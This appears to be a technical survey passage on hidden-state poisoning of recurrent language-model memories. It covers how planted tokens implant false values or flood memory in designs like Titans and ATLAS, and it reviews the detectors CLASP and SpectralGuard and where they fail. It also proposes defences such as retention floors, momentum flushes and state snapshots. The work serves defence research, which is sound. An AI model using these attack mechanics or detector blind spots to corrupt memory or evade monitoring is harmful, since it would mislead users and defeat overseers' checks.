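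If those four writes had identical keys and values and a write strength of 0.3, they would store 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the value, compared with 30% for one write. They could not overshoot, because each write covers only the remaining error. In practice the writes differ. Song and Chen measured the distance between successive key-value pairs in models of 340 million parameters, on a scale where identical pairs score 0 and unrelated vectors of equal length score about 1.4. The new blend reduced this distance from 1.24 to 0.69 in the last layer of the Kimi-type model.

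In Titans, the text after a hostile token determines how long the token's write continues. Here the token itself also affects this, because its key helps determine the weight it receives in the next three windows. An attacker could look for words that keep that weight high, although the effect always ends after the fourth write.

### ATLAS: learning from a window of tokens

ATLAS, a successor to Titans from the same Google group, extends the window idea to the learning rule itself. Behrouz and colleagues summarise its Omega rule in *Nested Learning*. At each step, the memory learns from the last c tokens together:

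Mₜ = aₜMₜ₋₁ − Σ ωₜ,ᵢ∇ℓ(M; kᵢ, vᵢ), for i from t − c + 1 to t

The weight ωₜ,ᵢ sets how much token i counts at step t. This rule calculates a new gradient from the current memory at each step, whereas momentum repeats an old one. Suppose the window covers ten tokens, each step corrects 0.3 of the hostile token's remaining error, and the other keys are at right angles to the hostile one. Without decay, the memory returns 97% of the planted value by the time the token leaves the window, and the writing then stops. Under the Titans rule, with a carry-over gate of 0.9, the same write would overshoot towards three times the planted value.

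Repetition can make the memory unstable. If one word fills the whole window, the layer corrects the same error ten times at each step. If each correction has a weight of 0.3, the memory's answer eventually swings further from the target with every token. To prevent this, the weights would have to shrink whenever the keys in the window overlap.

ATLAS also changes the optimiser to Muon, which keeps a momentum buffer but orthogonalises it before each update, as LaCT does. Orthogonalising limits the growth of a hostile write, but it also enlarges weak ones. If the buffer holds a trusted gradient of size 10 and a hostile one of size 0.1 in an unrelated direction, exact orthogonalisation gives both the same size. A hostile gradient that has almost faded from the buffer could therefore still affect the memory at full strength. Practical versions approximate orthogonalisation in a few steps, which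 may leave very faint directions small.

### MIRAS: losses that limit surprise

MIRAS, a framework from the same group, treats the memory's loss and its form of forgetting as separate design choices. One MIRAS variant, Yaad, replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, whose gradient stops growing once the error passes a threshold. Google's announcement of Titans and MIRAS describes Yaad as less sensitive to outliers, such as a typo in a large document.

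If the threshold is 1 in each coordinate and a token writes half of its gradient, a memory that returns (2, 1) for the door changes less when a hostile token tries to write (0, 5). The threshold limits the errors of −2 and 4 to −1 and 1, so the answer moves to (1.5, 1.5) instead of the (1, 3) that the squared error would give. This weakens a single false value that is far from the truth, but not one that differs from it by less than 1 in each coordinate. The threshold also slows repairs. If the memory has come to return (0, 5), a user has to restate (2, 1) seven times to reduce the larger error from 4 to 0.5, compared with three times under the squared error.

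Behrouz and colleagues mention other penalties on the memory's size. One that penalises the sum of absolute values would shrink every entry by a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion. At 0.001 per token, an entry of 0.1 reaches zero after 100 tokens, while an entry of 1 falls only to 0.9. Such a rule would remove a faded instruction but leave a recent implant almost intact.

### Nested Learning: momentum as a memory

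In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues treat the momentum buffer itself as a memory, one that stores gradients. It therefore has the weakness of plain addition, because it cannot correct what it already holds. Their Delta Momentum gives the buffer a correction term. Writing g for the current gradient and leaving out an optional scaling matrix, the rule is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(ηₜI − gₜᵀgₜ) − θₜgₜ

For a matrix memory, this shrinks what the buffer holds under the current key, and more surprising tokens shrink it more. Suppose a hostile write is still in the buffer, the carry-over gate is 0.9, and the user restates the correct value under the same key with an error of size 0.5. The hostile part of the buffer shrinks to 0.65 of its size, compared with 0.9 in Titans.

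An attacker can cancel a user's pending write in the same way. Large errors are also dangerous in themselves, because an error of size 2 multiplies the buffered write by −3.1. A usable version therefore has to limit the gradient. Behrouz and colleagues propose the rule for training whole networks and illustrate it on a function of two variables, where it reached the solution faster than ordinary momentum.

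Hope, the model they build on these ideas, adds a chain of small networks that update at different rates. A network with interval C leaves its weights alone for C tokens and then applies the sum of all their updates at once:

W ← W − Σ θₜ∇ℓₜ, every C tokens

Suppose one network updates every 16 tokens and another every 4,096, and a hostile token arrives at position 100. Its content enters the fast network at token 112 and the slow one at token 4,096. If the weights of both are reset at token 2,000 but the software keeps the slow network's pending sum, the hostile content still enters that network at token 4,096. The pending sum has the same role here as the momentum buffer in Titans.

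Behrouz and colleagues argue that this arrangement resists forgetting, because knowledge lost from a fast network can survive in a slower one and partly return. This would help a user's instruction survive a flood, but it would also help an implant survive a reset if the implant had already reached the slower network.

The greater change is that they aim to remove the boundary between training and use. A model that keeps learning in its slow networks would carry planted content into later sessions, and clearing the fast memory could not remove it.

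### The designs compared

The last two columns give what the equations lead one to expect. Gated DeltaNet and Titans are there for comparison.

| Design | What decays together | Erasing separate from writing | Momentum buffer | Implant | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | a whole head | no | no | fades with everything else in the head | a few tokens can empty a head |
| Titans | the whole memory | no | yes | grows at first, can return after a wipe | spares the most recent content |
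| Kimi Delta Attention | one key channel | no | no | lasts in slow channels | may miss some channels |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | one key channel | in strength | no | as above, and can distort new writes | can also empty one address without a replacement |
| Erase-then-Delta Attention | one key channel | in address | no | the model can remove it selectively | can delete one rule and spare the rest |
| Sparse Delta Memory | the selected slots | no | no | stays until text selects its slots | short floods reach few slots |
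| ATLAS | the whole memory | no | yes, orthogonalised | the layer relearns it until it leaves the window | recent content can return from the window |
| MIRAS | depends on the variant | no | depends on the variant | a robust loss weakens single large writes | some penalties delete faint content first |
| Hope's chain of networks | no decay in the basic rule | no | depends on the optimiser | can survive in slower networks | slower networks may restore what is lost |

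## Detecting and limiting abuse of the gates

An update rule does not distinguish untrusted tokens from any others, so protection has to come from outside the rule. An operator can scan text for signs of an attack or restrict the gates while the model processes untrusted text. The two detectors built for recurrent memories check for sudden forgetting, and neither is likely to detect a planted value.

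### CLASP

CLASP scans a document before the main model processes it. A separate copy of Mamba-2.8B processes the text, and a classifier built from decision trees labels each token as hostile or harmless. The classifier can draw on 409 numbers from the outputs of 26 of Mamba's 64 blocks: 45 individual entries that hostile phrases tend to activate, and 14 summary statistics for each of the 26 blocks. The main results use the 200 most informative numbers.

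The test data are 2,483 résumés, each in three versions. One version is unchanged, one contains one or two hostile phrases, and one has harmless phrases of similar form in the same places. The 15 hostile phrases include fake error messages about lost memory and commands to ignore earlier text.

*CLASP* reports F1 scores, which reach 100% only if a detector finds every hostile item and raises no false alarms. Its detector scored 95.9% on single tokens and 99.3% on whole documents. The document score corresponds to false alarms on about 0.4% of harmless résumés. When the researchers held out whole groups of similar phrases from training, the document score averaged 91.6%. In the worst group it was 82.2%, where the detector caught 83% of hostile résumés and flagged about 9% of harmless ones. Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold to maximise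 the score on the test data.

Scanning runs at 1,032 tokens per second with a GPU and 32 CPU cores, and at 129 with one core. At the higher speed, a résumé takes just over a second and 100,000 tokens of web pages take about a minute and a half.

Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, who built CLASP, also devised the attack it detects. They tested CLASP only on their own phrases, in one kind of document, and not against an attacker who knows about the detector. Their labels are also questionable, because they treat as harmless a phrase saying that earlier content is safe. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, that phrase caused most of the damage that its hostile counterpart did. Training therefore taught CLASP to pass a damaging phrase, which suggests that it relies partly on whether a phrase mentions forgetting rather than on whether it causes forgetting.

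CLASP would probably miss a false door code unless one of these phrases came with it. The researchers recommend pairing CLASP with a general prompt-injection detector. CLASP could also miss a flood aimed at another design, because it measures the reaction of its own Mamba model, not the gates of the model it protects.

### SpectralGuard

SpectralGuard, by Bonetto, measures forgetting inside the running model. At each token it estimates the spectral radius of a layer's transition, which in Mamba is the layer's largest retention factor. If this factor is low, everything the layer stores is shrinking fast. A simple classifier combines 48 such statistics from 24 layers.

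In a test on 250 harmless and 250 hostile prompts, the monitor caught 245 of the hostile prompts and wrongly flagged 15 (6%) of the harmless ones. Its F1 score was 96.1%. A version that monitored only one layer flagged 67% of harmless prompts. When an attacker imitated the statistics of normal text, the full version caught 80% of hostile prompts and flagged 10% of harmless ones. Monitoring slowed generation by about 15%.

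It is unclear how far the test measures memory loss. The harmless prompts were Wikipedia text, and the hostile ones appear to have been text with shuffled words. In the layer the simpler version monitored, the average radius was 0.9086 for Wikipedia and 0.9090 for the shuffled text, so shuffling did not make that layer forget faster. Bonetto also compared harmless and hostile prompts across all 24 layers and reports that the hostile ones drove the radius below 0.30 in layers 4 to 10, but does not say there how those prompts were made. The classifier may therefore have detected real forgetting in those layers, or it may have learned to recognise scrambled text.

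A planted value changes what the memory holds, but not necessarily how fast it forgets. Bonetto acknowledges that SpectralGuard would miss attacks that corrupt part of the memory without changing the spectral radius, so it would probably miss an ordinary planted value.

The spectral radius measure would also need changes for other designs. In Gated DeltaNet, one step multiplies content at the current key by a(1 − β) and content at right angles to it by a. The spectral radius is therefore equal to a at any write strength β, so it does not change when a single address is overwritten. In Titans, the spectral radius of the memory and buffer together is the larger of a and η, so a complete wipe (a = 0) still gives 0.9 when the carry-over gate η is 0.9. A better way to detect floods would be to compare the product of each slow head's retention factors over a document with its usual value for text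 of that length.

False alarms matter because most pages are harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pages are hostile. At the rates in these tests, SpectralGuard would catch nearly all ten but raise about 600 false alarms. CLASP would raise about 40 if it had been trained on the attack phrases, and about 900 if the phrases resembled the group it detected worst.

### Detecting planted instructions

Prompt-injection detectors come closer to detecting planted content. Many use a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values just before it acts. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested such probes on six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, a Gated DeltaNet hybrid.

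One paper found that the usual test for attack detectors is too easy. A classifier given only text lengths and positions in the conversation ranked an attack above a harmless case 91% to 98% of the time, without using the model. Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the same conversations with the attack removed, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

Adding such harmless cases to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the improved probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications, and 82% in new ones. CLASP also trains on harmless phrases for a similar purpose, but SpectralGuard's test had no comparable control.

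The probes are designed to detect instructions that conflict with the user's request. A page that only gives a false door code contains no such instruction, so the probes are not meant to catch it either.

### Scaling the write gate

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) controls Gated DeltaNet's write gate directly, without retraining the model. The aim is to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's unsupported opinion, without making the model ignore evidence.

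Their method runs the model twice. In the first run, the model copies out the user's opinion and the part of any supplied passage that answers the question. Software then finds those words in the prompt. In the second run, it changes the write strength β at their positions:

- for opinion tokens, β becomes αβ
- for evidence tokens, β becomes β + ρ(1 − β)

With α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, a write strength of 0.4 falls to 0.12 for an opinion and rises to 0.7 for evidence. The software makes a corresponding change to the weights in the attention layers. These are the results for the three Qwen hybrids, in percent:

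| Model | Followed a false opinion: normally | with scaling | Followed the passage: normally | with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.3 | 10.8 | 50.3 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.5 | 6.0 | 50.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.1 | 4.3 | 57.0 | 62.6 |

Generation took 1.33 times as long on Qwen3.5-9B. The result depended on the choice of tokens. When He and colleagues applied the same changes to random tokens, that model followed false opinions 30.2% of the time and the passage 42.0% of the time, which is worse than with no changes.

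In a further test on Qwen3.5-9B, hiding the user's opinion from the attention layers alone did not have the same effect as deleting it from the prompt, because the Gated DeltaNet layers still wrote it into memory. When He and colleagues also closed the write gates, 52 of 55 short answers matched those after deletion word for word. However, full suppression lowered the model's accuracy from 97.3% to 92.9% when the user's opinion was correct.

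The method would need several changes to defend against planted text. It strengthens supplied passages, and in the conflict tests He and colleagues altered those passages to support a false answer and counted following them as success. To protect an agent reading a stranger's web page, the method would have to weaken such text instead. The model also chooses the tokens itself after reading text that may be hostile, so a secure version would need another source for the labels.

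Weakening every write from a page also weakens what the user wanted from it. The page may still cause harm, because normalisation can restore a faint planted value to full size if nothing competes with it. Closing the write gate doesn't stop decay. With a retention factor of 0.99 per token, a 500-token page that writes nothing still reduces earlier content to 0.7% of its original strength.

### Knowing which tokens are untrusted

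A control can treat untrusted text differently only if it can identify where that text begins and ends. An application usually has this information when it inserts a web page or an email into the prompt, but not when a user pastes a stranger's email into a message. *BASIS* (2026), a defence that monitors attention, likewise works only if the defender can identify which parts of the prompt are instructions and which are data.

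The labels then have to reach the software that computes the gates. Even correct labels don't follow an untrusted page's content after the page ends. Attention can mix that content into the vectors of later, trusted tokens, and the model's answer can repeat it. An operator would therefore have to treat text that the model writes from an untrusted page as untrusted too.

With such labels, the equations suggest several safeguards:

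| Safeguard | Harm it mainly limits | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-gate scaling | planted content, overwriting | weakens useful content too | tested against sycophancy |
| Retention floor | floods | implants and clutter last longer | proposed, from the equations |
| Momentum flush | growth of an implant after the page ends | stops useful carry-over too | proposed, from the equations |
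| Saving and restoring the state | planted and lost content | discards the document | proposed, from the equations |
| Repeating instructions | loss of chosen rules | more text to read | a related reminder tested on Mamba |

Limits on the step size or gradient would also restrict what one token can write, but they would slow legitimate writes and corrections as well.

### A floor on retention

The simplest protection against a flood is to keep the retention factor a from falling below a fixed floor while the model reads untrusted text. With a floor of 0.999, at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, of earlier content survives the decay from 500 tokens. A seven-token flood with a = 0.5 would leave 99.3% of earlier content instead of 0.8%.

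This guarantee does not cover overwriting. With random keys and the mean write strength that Kozyrev and Maiboroda measured in Qwen3.8-27B, 500 tokens would overwrite all but 17% of an old answer. Decay at the floor would reduce that to about 11%. Scaling the write strength to 30% as well would leave about 36%.

The floor also preserves 61% of an implant from the start of the page. A typical head in that model has a retention factor of about 0.97, so it holds the equivalent of about 33 recent writes. At the floor, it could accumulate the equivalent of up to 394 writes over the page, which makes all of them harder to read. Qwen3.8-27B scored lower in mathematics with a faulty forget gate, which suggests that this accumulation does harm performance.

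Applying the floor only to slow heads should interfere less with normal forgetting. A half-life of 1,000 tokens means an average retention factor of 0.9993, which is already above the floor. Ordinary text would seldom trigger it, unless those heads do most of their forgetting in rare large drops. Fast heads could still clear clutter, and they would soon lose the user's instructions anyway.

### Clearing momentum at the boundary

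In a Titans-style memory, software could set the carry-over gate to zero at the first trusted token after an untrusted page. This clears what the page left in the buffer, so the page's writes stop growing and cannot return from the buffer after a later wipe.

The flush mainly limits writes from roughly the last sentence or two of the page, because earlier writes have already had most of their effect. With a carry-over gate of 0.9 and no decay, each write eventually reaches ten times its initial size. Flushing right after the page prevents 90% of that total for the last token, 31% for the token ten places earlier, and 9% for the token 22 places earlier. For a 500-token page whose tokens all write equally strongly, it prevents less than 2% of the total.

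A second flush at the start of the page would keep the user's last words from carrying over into it, but those words would lose the same reinforcement. It is better to set the user's buffer aside, start the page with an empty one, and restore the user's buffer afterwards. This takes as much extra storage as the memory itself.

A new chunk should also start at both boundaries, because otherwise trusted and untrusted tokens could share a stale measure of surprise. In Momentum DeltaNet, the carry-over gate has a floor, so a single token cannot flush the buffer and the software would have to clear it directly.

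### Saving and restoring the state

A snapshot protects against both kinds of harm. The software copies the recurrent state before the model reads the page and restores it after the model finishes its task. This undoes both additions to the recurrent memory and erasures from it. At Olmo Hybrid's 1.05 MiB per layer, a snapshot of a model with 48 recurrent layers takes only about 50 MiB.

The copy has to include the momentum buffer, if there is one, and the last few tokens held by the short convolution. In a hybrid, the software must also delete the page's keys and values from the attention layers, or those layers can write the same content back. Hope's slower networks and their pending updates would need the same treatment.

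Restoring the state also discards everything useful from the document. An application can save some of it by having the model write a short extract before the restore and read it back in afterwards. The extract can carry planted content too, and a free-form summary can include both false information and instructions. The application can reduce this risk by restricting the extract's format. If it accepts only a four-digit door code, for example, an attacker can still supply a false code but not an instruction.

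A snapshot could also make detectors more useful. If an alarm came after the model had read a hostile phrase, the operator could restore the saved state to recover what the memory had lost. Restoring it only after an alarm would keep the content of other documents in memory, but also anything the detector missed.

### Repeating key instructions

An application can also repeat its important rules after every untrusted document. If a rule has faded to 1% of its original size, one repetition under the same key at a write strength of 0.5 restores it to about 50%, and three restore it to 88%. The repetition is also newer than the document, so later decay no longer favours the attacker. Repeating a rule weakens a false value stored under the same key but leaves implants under unrelated keys almost unchanged.

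Repeating 100 tokens of rules after each of 50 pages adds 5,000 tokens of text. It also protects only the rules that the developer chose to repeat, not a detail the user mentioned halfway through the session.

The closest test is the reminder that Le Mercier and colleagues placed at the end of some RoBench-25 prompts. These are Mamba-2.8B's scores with that reminder and with the opening warning, where 0 means guessing:

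| Added text | No hostile phrase | Average over seven hostile phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Warning at the start | 0.192 | 0.120 |
| Reminder at the end | 0.275 | 0.165 |
| Both | 0.208 | 0.119 |

The reminder recovered about half of the loss, or nine more correct answers out of 240. Some of that gain is unrelated to the attack, because the reminder also added four correct answers when there was no hostile phrase. The reminder did not repeat the abstract, so any content it helped the model recall must still have been in memory. Repeating a rule in full should help even after a complete wipe, because it supplies the content again.
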